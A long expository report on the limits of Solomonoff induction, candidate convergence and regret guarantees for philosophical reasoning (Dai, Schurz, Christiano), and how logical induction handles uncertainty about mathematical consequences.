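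So the choice of machine may matter forever for predictors that someone can run, even though its effect eventually disappears for uncomputable ones. Admitting only approximations that give probability 0 to the same sequences might avoid this, but they would then all exclude some computable sequence in advance, which defeats the purpose of M. A defender could also say that M represents their real opinion and the approximations are just tools for reporting it. But it is hard to see what would make this true of a finite person or machine whose behaviour always fits some computable predictor, so the dilemma seems sound.

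### Random sequences on which M fails

Even M converges only with probability 1, which leaves room for exceptions. These may or may not all be freak sequences, such as an endless run of 1s from a fair coin. In the 1960s Per Martin-Löf gave an exact definition of a typical sequence. In Levin's version, a sequence is Martin-Löf random for a law μ if there is a constant c such that M assigns every beginning of the sequence at most c times the probability μ assigns it. Such sequences pass every effective test of randomness, including the law of large numbers, and together they have probability 1.

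A textbook and a later article gave a mistaken proof that M converges on every random sequence. Hutter and Muchnik's 2004 paper, *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*, constructed a version of M and a random sequence on which it doesn't converge. The true law in their example is a fair coin. They start from any version of M and build the sequence α bit by bit. The next bit is 0 if M gives the sequence extended by 0 no more probability than the coin does, and 1 otherwise. This keeps M's probability at or below the coin's at every length, so α is random.

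They then define a semimeasure ν that spreads the coin's probability only over sequences that come before α in dictionary order. A program can approach α from that side, so ν is semicomputable. Wherever α has a 0, every sequence that agrees with α up to that point and then has a 1 comes later in the order, so ν gives the 0 a probability of 1. A mixture of eight parts ν and one part the original M still dominates every semicomputable semimeasure, so it is a legitimate version of M. Yet the mixture gives the next bit of α a probability of at least 2/3, when the true probability is 1/2, at a share of positions that does not shrink to zero.

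Hutter and Muchnik didn't know whether a better choice of M would avoid the problem. Lattimore and Hutter proved in *On Martin-Löf convergence of Solomonoff's mixture* (2013) that no universal mixture converges on all Martin-Löf random sequences. Saarinen's *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (2025) extends both failures from the fair coin to other computable laws that satisfy a boundedness condition.

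The exceptions have a total probability of 0, so someone who watches a real coin has no reason to expect one. A sequence that a program prints is never an exception, because its law gives it probability 1. However, the result does show that dominance has a drawback. Hutter and Muchnik also construct a semicomputable predictor that converges on every random sequence of every computable law, but it doesn't dominate all semicomputable semimeasures. The plain mixture of computable measures converges on all these sequences too, but it isn't even computable in the limit.

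### How slowly the errors disappear

The finite total error does not determine how fast the errors shrink. Miyabe studies this question for computable predictors in *Rate of Convergence of Computable Predictions* (2025). Miyabe calls one predictor more general than another if the first dominates the second, and proves that this holds exactly when the first's total expected error, measured by relative entropy, exceeds the second's by at most a fixed amount under every law. No computable predictor is the most general, but Miyabe derives properties that all sufficiently general ones share.

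One shared property is slow convergence. For any computable law, the total expected error of a sufficiently general predictor is finite but Martin-Löf random. A program can approach the total from below by adding up the errors bit by bit, but it can't work out how much error is still to come. If it could, it could calculate the total to any accuracy, which no program can do for a random number. For any computable function that falls steadily to 0, however slowly, the error still to come will eventually be larger than that function.

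A sequence of 0s shows where the slowness comes from. A general predictor has to reserve some probability for "0s up to bit n, then a 1", for every n, and it has to reserve more if n has a short description. For example, 1,048,576 has a short description because it is 2^20, whereas most numbers of that size take about 20 bits or more to specify. Miyabe finds that, for any computable sequence, the probability of the wrong bit at position n is 2^(−k) up to a constant factor, where k is the length of the shortest program that prints n within a suitable time limit. Hutter and Muchnik give the same formula, without the time limit, for M on a sequence of 0s. The probability M gives to a 1 therefore rises again at every position that is easy to describe, however late. A predictor that always predicted 0 would make no errors on this sequence, but it would fail on any other.

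### One decision that cannot be undone

M's bounds limit the expected sum of its errors over the whole sequence. Hutter and Muchnik show that the actual total is also unlikely to be much higher than that limit. Under a law with a 100-bit program, the limit is about 69 by their measure of error, and the chance that the total exceeds it by 20 or more is at most about 1 in 22,000. But we can't tell from these results when the errors will occur.

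The bounds don't guarantee a good forecast for a single irreversible decision that depends on one bit. M may make only a few thousand bad forecasts in the infinite future, but this could be one of them. Hutter and Muchnik don't discuss such decisions, but this follows from the form of the bounds. Hutter's bound for general losses doesn't help either, because it grows in proportion to the most that a player can lose in one round. If one decision puts a million at stake and all the others put 1 at stake, the bound for a 100-bit law permits more than a hundred losses of a million, so it can't rule out one.

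Setting the date of the decision at random would help. If we pick it from the first 10 million bits without looking at the sequence, the chance that M's forecast is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 1 in 2,900 under the same 100-bit law. But important decisions often come up because circumstances have changed, and Solomonoff's example of a switch from algebra to linguistics suggests that forecasts are likely to be worst at such times.

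### Is M still useful as an ideal?

Solomonoff knew that nobody could compute M, but he wrote in 1997 that it could still serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems" (quoted in Sterkenburg). Rathmanner and Hutter similarly defend M as a definition of optimal induction against which we can judge practical methods. Sterkenburg compares M with the norms of ideal epistemology, which describe perfectly rational belief even though no actual person satisfies them.

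Sterkenburg doubts that M gives much guidance even so. For any computable method, one can choose a universal machine and a set of finite limits that make the method count as an approximation of M. The claim that a field of research is moving closer to M is therefore true whatever its researchers do. The advice to approximate M is also unhelpful because there are infinitely many versions of M, and the convergence theorem applies equally to all of them. The theorem doesn't rank their approximations either, and no computable approximation has the universal convergence that made M attractive. In his view, the advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks it would be more useful to examine the assumptions that any workable method has to make.

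Norton argues that no calculus of induction could avoid such assumptions. He calls a calculus complete if the deductive relations among propositions are enough to determine how strongly each one supports another. He also requires these strengths to be stable, so that splitting propositions into ever finer cases, such as an eclipse in the morning or in the afternoon, eventually stops making a difference. Adding a continuity condition, he proves that any such calculus is trivial, because all its strengths of support approach a single value.

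The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose A and B are mutually exclusive possibilities with the same logical role. If A is split into 99 cases, it makes up 99 of the 100 cases, so a typical calculus will assign A more strength than B. If B is split instead, the same calculus will assign B more strength. The deductive relations don't determine which split is right, so the strengths can be stable only if the calculus ignores the difference between 99 cases and one.

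M avoids this result because its weights come from outside the deductive relations, and Norton uses Solomonoff's weights as an example of such outside content. He traces them to an assumption that the world is of a kind that warrants preferring algorithmically simple hypotheses. That assumption needs its own evidence. One could extend the calculus to include that evidence, but the theorem would also apply to the extended calculus.

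Norton's theorem counts against Carnap's hope of calculating how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis without any outside judgment. It doesn't affect the regret bound, which holds for any positive weights, whether or not the world is simple. Someone who accepts the theorem can still value M for its low total loss, but can't regard M's probabilities as the objectively correct degrees of support.

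Sterkenburg's criticism is convincing about the choice between approximations, but a more modest guarantee still holds, because the regret bound also applies to mixtures that a computer can run. An equally weighted mixture of 1,000 computable predictors has a regret of at most about 10 bits relative to each of them on every sequence. Doubling the number of predictors adds only 1 bit to this limit. By Putnam's argument, the mixture will still fail on some computable sequences, and somebody has to decide which predictors to include.

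## What would a similar guarantee for philosophy say?

Proving a theorem like the regret bound requires six things: a class of rival methods, a set of questions, something that counts as an outcome, a scoring rule, starting weights and a definition of success. This list is based on Sterkenburg's version of the theorem. Sterkenburg doesn't apply it to philosophy, so that step is this report's inference.

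For M, the rivals are computable predictors, and the next bit is both the question and the outcome. In philosophy, a rival method could be a person, a school or a computer program, and it might produce a new distinction instead of a probability. The questions also change, because philosophers often decide that a question was badly put and replace it. Outcomes are the hardest part. If a philosopher gives a probability of 0.9 to the claim that free will is compatible with determinism, the log loss is 0.15 if the claim is true and 3.32 if it is false, but nobody can say which loss to record. (Proofs do reveal many answers in mathematics, which is what makes the theory of logical induction possible there.)

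A guarantee can have all six parts and still be empty. A hundred yes-or-no questions have 2^100 possible sets of answers. If every question has a right answer, one of these sets is entirely correct, and a method that recites it has no loss. An equal mixture of all the sets has a regret of 100 bits relative to that method, but so does guessing fifty-fifty on each question. The guarantee is informative only if some method much shorter than the list of answers does well.

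Three candidates fill in the parts differently:

| Part | Forecasting opinion | Success in the limit | Regret against rival methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | All computable predictors | None | A pool of methods of inquiry |
| Questions | What will philosophers conclude? | A fixed class of philosophical questions | A series of philosophical questions |
| Outcome | The recorded conclusion | The right answer, which nobody reveals | A verdict on each answer, from a source still to be found |
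| Scoring rule | Log loss | Right or wrong | A loss between 0 and 1 |
| Starting weights | 2^(−K) | None | Equal |
| Success | Small total regret | Finitely many revisions, then the right answer forever | An average loss close to the best method's |

### Forecasting what philosophers will conclude

Suppose a panel of philosophers votes on a question each month, and a reasoner forecasts each vote. The first candidate guarantee is that the reasoner's total log loss exceeds that of any computable predictor ν by at most K(ν) bits. This is just the regret bound, which M satisfies on every sequence of bits, including a sequence of votes.

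But the theorem covers only predictions of the panel's opinion. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published cases in which someone's justified belief is true by luck and, as most philosophers now agree, is not knowledge. Suppose that in each of the 13 years before that, most of the panel accepted the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. A forecaster who gave acceptance a probability of 0.9 each year would have lost about 2 bits in total. A philosopher who had privately found Gettier's cases, and who gave the definition a 0.9 probability of being false, would have lost about 43 bits by using that number each year as the probability that the panel would reject it. M's predictions would have come to resemble the forecaster's.

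One could still try to model the process behind the opinions. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Wei Dai considers training a machine-learning system on the observable behaviour of people doing philosophy. He divides philosophy into proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and updating a hidden mental state that affects how people do the other two. He thinks evaluation might be fairly easy to learn, but there are few examples of people proposing important new ideas, and nobody can observe the hidden state. Without understanding how people do philosophy, we also couldn't tell whether the system would eventually reach different answers than they would.

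A commenter suggested building successively better models of philosophy and testing them against human reasoning they had not seen. Dai replied that the models might fail on whole classes of problems that nobody would think to test, because nobody yet knows those problems exist. The regret bound doesn't remove this worry, because it allows a burst of errors whenever the kind of question changes.

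### Settling on the right answer eventually

Forecasts of opinion would be more valuable if opinion eventually became correct. The second candidate guarantee is that, for every question in some class, the reasoner eventually reaches the right answer and never changes it.

Dai's model for this is the General Turing Machine, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine solves a problem by printing the answer and stopping. A General Turing Machine may edit what it has already printed, and it counts as solving the problem if it makes finitely many edits and the final output is correct, even if it never stops running. It can therefore solve problems that no ordinary machine can. To find out whether a program halts, the machine prints "runs forever" and starts running the program. If the program halts, the machine changes its output to "halts". The output is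 eventually correct for every program, after at most one edit. But while the output is "runs forever", nobody can tell whether it will change.

Dai thinks philosophy looks a lot like this. People keep changing their minds in response to new arguments, and they never know when they have reached a correct answer. In mathematics, he says, a proof can end a dispute, but there may be no fixed number of rounds of debate that would settle every philosophical question. He claims only that if philosophy does converge, this is what convergence would be like for the people involved.

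The second candidate's weakness is that it is compatible with any finite history. Two thousand years of disagreement don't count against it, and neither would two thousand years of agreement on a wrong answer. It also assumes that each question has a right answer, which many philosophers deny for ethics.

In the halting example, the machine succeeds because the program's halting eventually refutes the answer "runs forever" whenever it is wrong, and nothing refutes it when it is right. This suggests that a proof for philosophy would need to show that every wrong answer eventually meets a decisive objection, and that the right answer survives all objections or recovers from them. Dai's comparison does not establish this, and the defenders of a false theory might always find another reply.

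A limit on the number of revisions would make the guarantee much stronger. If a reasoner can revise an answer at most five times, its answer after the fifth revision is final. M has a similar limit on a sequence with a 100-bit program, since it gives the correct bit a probability below one half at most 100 times. A commenter on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* mentions related work by the philosopher Kevin Kelly, who observed that inductive methods must sometimes change their conclusions before reaching the truth and proposed that they do so as few times as possible. To apply this to philosophy, we would need to know how many attractive wrong answers a question has.

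Another difficulty is that a General Turing Machine works on a fixed problem. One critic of Dai's essay objected that philosophers are good at asking questions but bad at answering them, and that their real contribution is to isolate manageable problems for the sciences. Another commenter replied that physics is itself largely philosophy of the material world, so philosophy does produce answers. If questions usually stop being called philosophical once someone answers them, those that still are form a biased sample. That they remain unanswered is then weaker evidence against convergence than it seems, though it is still some evidence about those particular questions.

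A guarantee about the limit also does not protect a process that stops early. Dai concludes that anyone who had only one such machine, and could neither copy nor understand it, would want to surround it with layers of protection.

### Doing nearly as well as any rival method

The third candidate compares the reasoner with other methods instead of with the truth. It would guarantee that, over a long series of questions, the reasoner's average loss is close to that of the best method in the pool. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has developed a guarantee of this form for predictions in his work on meta-induction.

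Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, describes a game in which each of m methods announces a number between 0 and 1 before each event, such as a probability of rain. The meta-inductive predictor sees these numbers and announces a weighted average of them. After n rounds, a method with a total score of S gets a weight proportional to e^(ηS), where η = √(8 ln m / (n + 1)). A method's score in each round is 1 minus its loss. The loss must lie between 0 and 1, and the loss of an average of two forecasts must never exceed the average of their losses. Squared error satisfies both conditions. Then, on every sequence of events,

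best method's average score − meta-inductive predictor's average score ≤ 1.77 · √(ln m / n).

With ten methods, the gap is at most 0.085 after 1,000 rounds and 0.0085 after 100,000. With a thousand methods, it is at most 0.147 after 1,000 rounds. The total regret may keep growing, unlike M's, but the average regret goes to 0. Nobody has to understand the methods in the pool, as long as the predictor has access to their forecasts and track records. Schurz calls such methods accessible, and they may include astrologers and clairvoyants.

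The averaging is essential. Suppose there are two methods, each wrong whenever it leads and right whenever it is behind, and the first counts as the leader when they are tied. A predictor that always copies the leader is wrong in every round, although each method is right half the time. Schurz's predictor divides its weight between the two and does about as well as either, measured by the absolute distance between forecast and event.

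Schurz uses the theorem to answer Hume. Like Reichenbach, he gives up on proving that induction is reliable and argues that it is the best choice available. Reichenbach's version failed because a clairvoyant might outperform any inductive method, but Schurz's predictor would start following the clairvoyant. He argues that mathematics alone justifies meta-induction, and that the track record of ordinary inductive methods then justifies continuing to use them.

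We can imagine the same game with ten methods of philosophy, such as thought experiments, formal models and surveys of intuitions, each giving a probability to every question in a series. If someone revealed the right answers, the theorem would apply unchanged, and after 1,000 questions the weighted average would score within 0.085 of the best method. Without the answers, the methods can't be scored, so their weights stay equal.

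Sterkenburg raises a further problem, which would remain even if philosophers had scores. He argues that meta-induction justifies relying on induction only for now, and only for the next prediction. Schurz accepts that new evidence could overturn the verdict but doesn't think this is a defect, since the same is true of scientific theories. He takes the restriction to the next prediction more seriously. He extends the game to distant events and justifies some generalisations about them, but concedes that laws supposed to hold for all eternity require principles beyond predictive success. Many philosophical claims, such as "causes never come after their effects", are at least that general.

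A guarantee combining the second and third candidates would require the reasoner to settle on the right answer whenever some rival does. Sterkenburg notes that mixtures don't achieve this even for ordinary sequences, where every outcome is revealed. Suppose one predictor gives the correct bit at position n a probability of 1 − 1/n, starting at the second bit. Another gives it a probability of 1, except at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where it gives 1/2. The first predictor converges to certainty, but an equal mixture of the two never does, because the second predictor regains the larger weight between those positions. At each large power of two it has about two thirds of the weight, so the mixture gives the correct bit a probability of only about 2/3. The mixture's regret relative to the first predictor still stays below 1 bit.

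### Optimality beyond prediction

Schurz has tried to extend arguments of this kind to the rest of reasoning. According to Pettigrew's *Gerhard Schurz's Optimality Justifications* (2024), Schurz's book aims to justify induction, classical deductive logic, and abduction (inference to the best explanation). In the summary of a talk at UC Irvine, *Optimality Justifications* (2024), Schurz describes the general aim as showing that a method is the best accessible one for a given goal. He then uses separate "optimality principles" to move from the method to the particular beliefs it produces.

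For logic, Schurz relies on translation instead of scores. Some logics allow sentences to be undetermined as well as true or false. One can express such a logic in classical terms by adding the phrases "it is true that", "it is false that" and "it is undetermined that", because each resulting sentence is either true or false. Someone who starts with classical logic can therefore adopt anything useful in the rival logic without losing anything. Schurz gives a translation method for logics with finitely many truth values and conjectures that a similar method works for all the others.

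This resembles dominance, because M also does well by containing its rivals. It is the most promising part of Schurz's programme for philosophy, since it needs no revealed outcomes. But it doesn't single out one logic, because one can also translate classical logic into three-valued logic, so the three-valued logician can use the same argument. Translation also preserves what a logic can express without settling which of its claims are true.

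Abduction is harder to justify because, although astronomers can check a theory's predictions about where a planet will appear, nobody can directly check whether the theory's unobservable parts exist. Schurz therefore doesn't apply meta-induction to claims about those parts. He argues that the simplest and most unified theory is the best tool available, since people will notice and correct any error that affects its predictions, and an error that never affects them does no practical harm. That may be good enough for physics, but it won't satisfy someone who wants to know whether an animal is conscious, because an error about that could matter a great deal even if it never showed up in any prediction.

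### Dominance without scores

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a kind of dominance that doesn't use outcomes. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), he asks when a question-answering system A, such as a team of people or a structured debate, is better informed than another computation C. He intended the comparison for supervising AI systems, where A would have to understand all the information C has.

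The definition starts by attributing beliefs to both A and C. We find out what A believes by asking it. C may not answer questions, so we infer its beliefs from its behaviour, as when someone infers from a chess program's moves that it considers a position lost. Christiano allows any reasonable way of inferring C's beliefs and requires A to compete with the beliefs that each one produces.

A third party, here called the judge, then compares the two sets of beliefs. A dominates C in the judge's view if, for every bounded quantity X and every simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

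J(X | Φ) = J(A's estimate of X | Φ),

where J is the judge's expectation. Suppose A gives a claim a probability of 30 percent and C gives it 80 percent. A judge who learns both numbers must then also arrive at 30 percent. C's opinion makes no further difference, because the judge expects A to have taken into account whatever C knows.

No fixed system can dominate every computation, since some computation will always be more sophisticated. Christiano therefore looks for a family of systems, with a system A for each computation C, in which A dominates C but is only slightly more powerful. He calls such a family ascription universal. The idea is modeled on the universal Turing machine, which is only modestly slower than the machines it simulates.

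This definition can apply to philosophy without changes, because a judge can have expectations about questions whose answers nobody will ever reveal. But the guarantee depends on the judge. In Christiano's example, a debate refereed by Alice can't be universal from his perspective unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. Conversely, if a judge trusts a guru completely, the guru dominates every rival from that judge's perspective, however bad the guru's answers are.

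Christiano concedes that C will sometimes beat A by luck, when it makes an assumption that A considers silly but that turns out to be right. He argues that we worry about C because we have reasons to expect trouble, and that dominance removes those reasons. In the comments, Wei Dai questioned why anyone should accept the verdict of a judge who knows less than they do. Christiano replied that the dependence on a judge was probably a flaw in this first definition, and he hoped that a better one would use the notion of justified belief directly. How to define justified belief is itself an open problem in philosophy, and Christiano noted that philosophers had worked on it at length without making enough progress for his purposes.

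The judge's reasons for trust can also depend on revealed outcomes. Christiano's main examples are programs found by searching for whatever predicted known answers well. The judge trusts such a program because of its record, so A has to understand what the program has learned. He also describes trust without a record, such as when people rely on barely tested code because they understand why it should work. If a trusted process designs a new method of reasoning, the judge may trust the new method for the same reason. Philosophical methods mostly have this second kind of support, which is only as good as the reasoning at the start of the chain.

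### The choice of hypotheses is also a philosophical question

All these guarantees assume a class of rivals or hypotheses. Deciding what belongs in the class is a philosophical question, so a full method of philosophy would have to answer it too. In his 2005 mailing list post *is induction unformalizable?*, Wei Dai used a story to show how universal induction fails to answer this question.

Suppose aliens offer to sell humans black boxes that solve the halting problem by reporting whether any given program ever halts. Scientists run every test they can think of on a free sample and find no mistakes, and many people are ready to buy. But the AI that protects Earth from fraud uses a universal prior over computable worlds, none of which can contain such a box. It therefore attributes the sample's perfect record to chance. No further evidence would change its verdict, because a hypothesis that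 starts with zero weight can never gain any.

Dai concludes that the universal prior doesn't fully capture ordinary inductive reasoning, since people would not rule out the aliens' claim forever. Basing the prior on a stronger kind of machine that can solve the halting problem doesn't fix this, because the new prior gives zero probability to boxes that solve the halting problem for the stronger machines. Dai had earlier proposed weighting objects by the length of their shortest description in the language of set theory, whether or not a program could compute them. But a device that decides every statement of set theory has no finite description in that language, so its probability is again zero.

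In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012), Dai added an argument that applies to any probability distribution P. The smallest whole number to which P gives a probability below some tiny threshold has a short description, so a good formalisation of Occam's razor ought to give that number a higher probability than P does. Commenters objected that the description doesn't allow anyone to compute the number, and that it is only short if P is simple. Dai answered that uncomputable physics might allow someone to build a device that finds the number and shows it to us.

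Replying to the 2005 story on the same list (2005), Hal Finney asked how well anyone could test such a box, and suggested that the aliens might only have found an efficient method for a large class of hard but computable problems. Ben Goertzel, quoted in Bruno Marchal's message (2005), thought the story counted against formalising induction through program length, but not against formalising it in other ways. He preferred to tie the meaning of probabilities to a reasoner's experience. Others have pointed out that no finite set of tests can distinguish a true halting box from one that searches for a proof of halting up to some enormous length. Such a search is computable, so it has a positive prior probability.

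Another reply is that if human reasoning is computable, M contains a predictor that reasons exactly as the convinced scientists do, so by the regret bound M will forecast almost as well as they do. M would forecast the box's verdicts very well. Suppose people ask it about the first 1,048,576 programs on a list, which takes about 120 years at one query per hour. Anyone who knew how many of these programs halt could find out which ones do by running them all side by side until that many had stopped. That number takes about 20 bits to write down, so a program of about 20 bits, plus a fixed length for the procedure, generates every correct verdict. M's total loss can't exceed that program's length, while fifty-fifty guessing would lose more than a million bits.

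This calculation, which is not Dai's, bears on his 2012 question of whether Solomonoff induction is good enough in practice even if its beliefs are wrong. The ideal version is good enough for forecasting the box. But M never gives any weight to the hypothesis that the box solves the halting problem in general. As the verdicts accumulate, M moves from one computable explanation to a slightly longer one. If the aliens are telling the truth, M forecasts nearly every verdict correctly but is permanently wrong about what the box is. Philosophers usually care about questions of that kind, about what something is, so a small regret on outcomes would not be enough for them.

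In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai suggested that if the universal prior is wrong, this seems to be an objective truth that doesn't depend on how human minds work, and that an agent that can't perceive it is defective. He was unsure whether this intuition was correct or how to check it.

### What the diagonal argument implies

Putnam's diagonal argument has a direct counterpart for philosophy, which none of these works spells out. Suppose p is a program that gives a probability to every yes-or-no question, and someone asks, "Will p give yes a probability of one half or less on this question?" The right answer is yes if it does and no if it doesn't, so p loses at least 1 bit in either case. A rival that runs p and reports the result loses nothing. As more such questions are asked, p's regret relative to this rival grows without limit.

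Letting p revise its answers forever doesn't help, because one can still ask, "Will p's final answer to this question be no?" If p settles on yes, its final answer isn't no, so yes is wrong. If it settles on no, the correct answer is yes. If it never settles, it has not answered. So no such machine can satisfy the second candidate for every question, just as moving to predictors that are computable in the limit didn't make universal prediction possible.

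These questions are contrived, and they don't show that a computable method must fail on causation or ethics, where the right answers, if they exist, aren't chosen to defeat it. The argument rules out a guarantee that covers every question and every computable rival. One could exclude questions that refer to the method itself, but philosophers need to ask some of these, such as whether their own method considers enough hypotheses.

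If human reasoning is computable, the diagonal argument applies to people too, so having a universal method can't be what separates them from Dai's fraud-detecting AI. A more plausible difference is that people don't commit to a fixed class of hypotheses and can add a new one when somebody thinks of it. Schurz has a version of his theorem for pools of methods that grow over time, so a reasoner can add methods and still have a regret guarantee. But something has to supply the new methods. If a program does, the program and the pool together form one computable method, and the diagonal argument applies to that method. If people supply them by having new ideas, the guarantee covers how well the reasoner uses those ideas, but not whether anyone ever thinks of the right ones.

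## Does logical induction already give such a guarantee for mathematical questions?

Logical induction largely gives such a guarantee for questions that a proof can answer. A logical inductor is a computable procedure that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities as proofs come in. Its probabilities converge to 1 for every provable sentence and to 0 for every refutable one, and they often get close long before anyone finds the proof. They also converge for sentences that can be neither proved nor refuted, but not necessarily to the right answer. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defined these procedures and proved that they exist. Of the results proved so far, this is the closest to a guarantee for reasoning whose evidence consists of arguments instead of observations.

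### Uncertainty about what follows

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because a mathematical truth follows from anything. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

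Mathematicians don't reason like this. After Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. But they couldn't use probability theory to work out how much to raise it. The survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents logical induction as an answer to this problem.

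### Prices for sentences

The definition describes a market in which the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) for every sentence φ on each day n. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75 percent. The reasoner must buy and sell shares at these prices.

Meanwhile, a theorem prover outputs a growing list of proved sentences. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA, the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

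A trader is a program that produces a strategy for each day. The strategy determines how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, given the prices so far. The time a trader takes to write the strategy for day n may grow no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. The strategy must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price leads to only a tiny change in the number of shares traded.

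It remains to say when a trader has beaten the market. Call a world plausible on day n if it makes every sentence true or false, respects "and", "or" and "not", and makes everything on that day's list true. If W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) is the value in world W of all trades up to day n, including the cash paid, a trader exploits the market when the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n }

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks a bounded amount and can gain without bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

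### Two ways to exploit a bad price

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and the theorem prover proves this sentence on day 10. A trader buys one share a day. After nine days it has spent $4.50, which it would lose in the plausible worlds where the sentence is still false. The proof on day 10 rules those worlds out. The trader's ten shares are now worth $10 and cost $5, so it is $5 ahead in every plausible world. By day 1,000 it is $500 ahead, and its gains keep growing. A logical inductor therefore can't leave the price at 50 cents forever.

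However, it could do so for any finite time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after its prices are changed on finitely many days, for example by setting every price on day 23 to 0.

A trader can exploit another kind of mispricing without any proof. Suppose φ costs 50 cents and "not φ" costs 40 cents. Each day, the trader buys one share of each for a total of 90 cents. In every plausible world exactly one of the two is true, so the pair is worth $1 and the trader gains 10 cents at no risk. The trade doesn't depend on what φ means or on anyone ever finding out whether it is true.

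M mixes predictors that each have to forecast the whole sequence, whereas a trader only has to detect one flaw in the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this one of the main reasons their approach works.

### What follows from the criterion

Most of the theorems have the same kind of proof. If a market lacked some desirable property, a trader could exploit the market, so every logical inductor has the property.

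For every sentence φ, the prices Pₙ(φ) converge to a limit P∞(φ). If the price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at each high, gaining at least 20 cents per cycle while never holding more than one share.

*Coherence in the limit.* The limiting prices obey the laws of probability:

- if the axioms prove φ, then P∞(φ) = 1;
- if they refute φ, then P∞(φ) = 0;
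- if they prove that φ and ψ are not both true, then P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ).

The two traders above show why the market can't permanently violate such rules.

The important property of logical inductors is that they can learn to price theorems near $1 before their proofs appear. Getting theorems right in the limit is easy on its own, since one could price every sentence at $0 until its proof appears and at $1 afterwards.

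*Provability induction.* If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ..., then Pₙ(φₙ) converges to 1, however long the proofs are. Suppose the proof of φ₁ takes 1 day, φ₂ takes 10 days, φ₃ takes 100, and so on. On day 10, the proof of φ₁₀ is still about a billion days away. Yet from some day onwards, the market prices each φₙ close to $1 by day n. Otherwise a trader could buy a share of φₙ whenever it cost less than 99 cents on day n, wait for the proof, make at least a cent of profit and start again.

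Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them. When there is no pattern to find, a logical inductor uses frequencies. For example, if no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, it learns to give each one a 10 percent probability of being a 7.

*Non-dogmatism.* If the axioms don't prove φ, then P∞(φ) < 1, and if they don't refute it, then P∞(φ) > 0. More exactly, every sentence that the axioms don't refute satisfies

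P∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ)),

where κ(φ) is the length of the shortest program that prints φ and C is a positive constant.

The trader behind the basic result spends 50 cents on a share of φ once the price is below 1/2, another 25 cents on a share once it is below 1/4, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. If the price fell towards 0, the trader would accumulate shares without limit, and if the axioms don't refute φ, there will always be a plausible world in which each share is worth $1. The trader gets rich only in that world and is never paid, but the gain still counts under the criterion, which is how the criterion can constrain the prices of sentences that will never be proved or disproved.

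*Dominance over M.* Add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, which the axioms never mention, and let them stand for the bits of a sequence. If P∞(x) is the limiting probability that the sequence begins with x, then for some positive constant C and every x,

P∞(x) > C · M(x).

The limit of a logical inductor dominates M, but not vice versa, so it inherits M's regret bound, up to a constant. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) qualifies this with "given enough time to think". A program computes the prices on any particular day, so Putnam's argument applies to them.

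### Dai's black boxes again

A stronger form of non-dogmatism covers infinite lists of claims. If a program can list the claims and they are consistent with the axioms, the limiting probability that the first n claims are all true never falls below some fixed positive number, however large n is. The paper doesn't apply this to Dai's story about aliens who sell halting boxes, but doing so would take only a short argument.

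A program can list the claims "the box's nth verdict is yes if and only if the nth program halts". These claims are consistent with the axioms, so a logical inductor assigns a positive limiting probability to the hypothesis that the box works, while M assigns it zero. The same is true of the set-theory box that defeated Dai's own proposal, because an infinite list of claims, one for each statement, can replace the missing finite description.

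So a logical inductor doesn't rule out in advance that the aliens are honest. This is an improvement over M, although the inductor's hypotheses are still limited to what the chosen language can express.

### How it gets around the diagonal argument

To build a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues list all efficiently computable traders and combine them into one. The kth trader on the list, held to a budget of b dollars, gets a weight of 2^(−k−b). On day n, the algorithm uses the combined trader's strategy to search for prices at which that strategy would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world, so the combined trader's total gain never reaches $1. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so none of them can.

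Suitable prices always exist because the strategies are continuous. Take the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". If traders could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other, they would trade at every price. With continuous strategies, they have to change gradually from buying to selling, so at some price in between they do neither. As n grows, the price of the nth such sentence on day n converges to 50 cents.

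This is nearly the question that defeats every computable forecaster of yes-or-no answers, and in one sense it defeats the logical inductor too. At a price of about 50 cents, the inductor loses about 1 bit on every such sentence, while a rival that can work out the exact price loses nothing. The criterion allows this loss because its traders can't respond sharply to tiny differences in price. Logical induction escapes Putnam's argument by using a more lenient standard of success, and such a standard may well be right for philosophy too.

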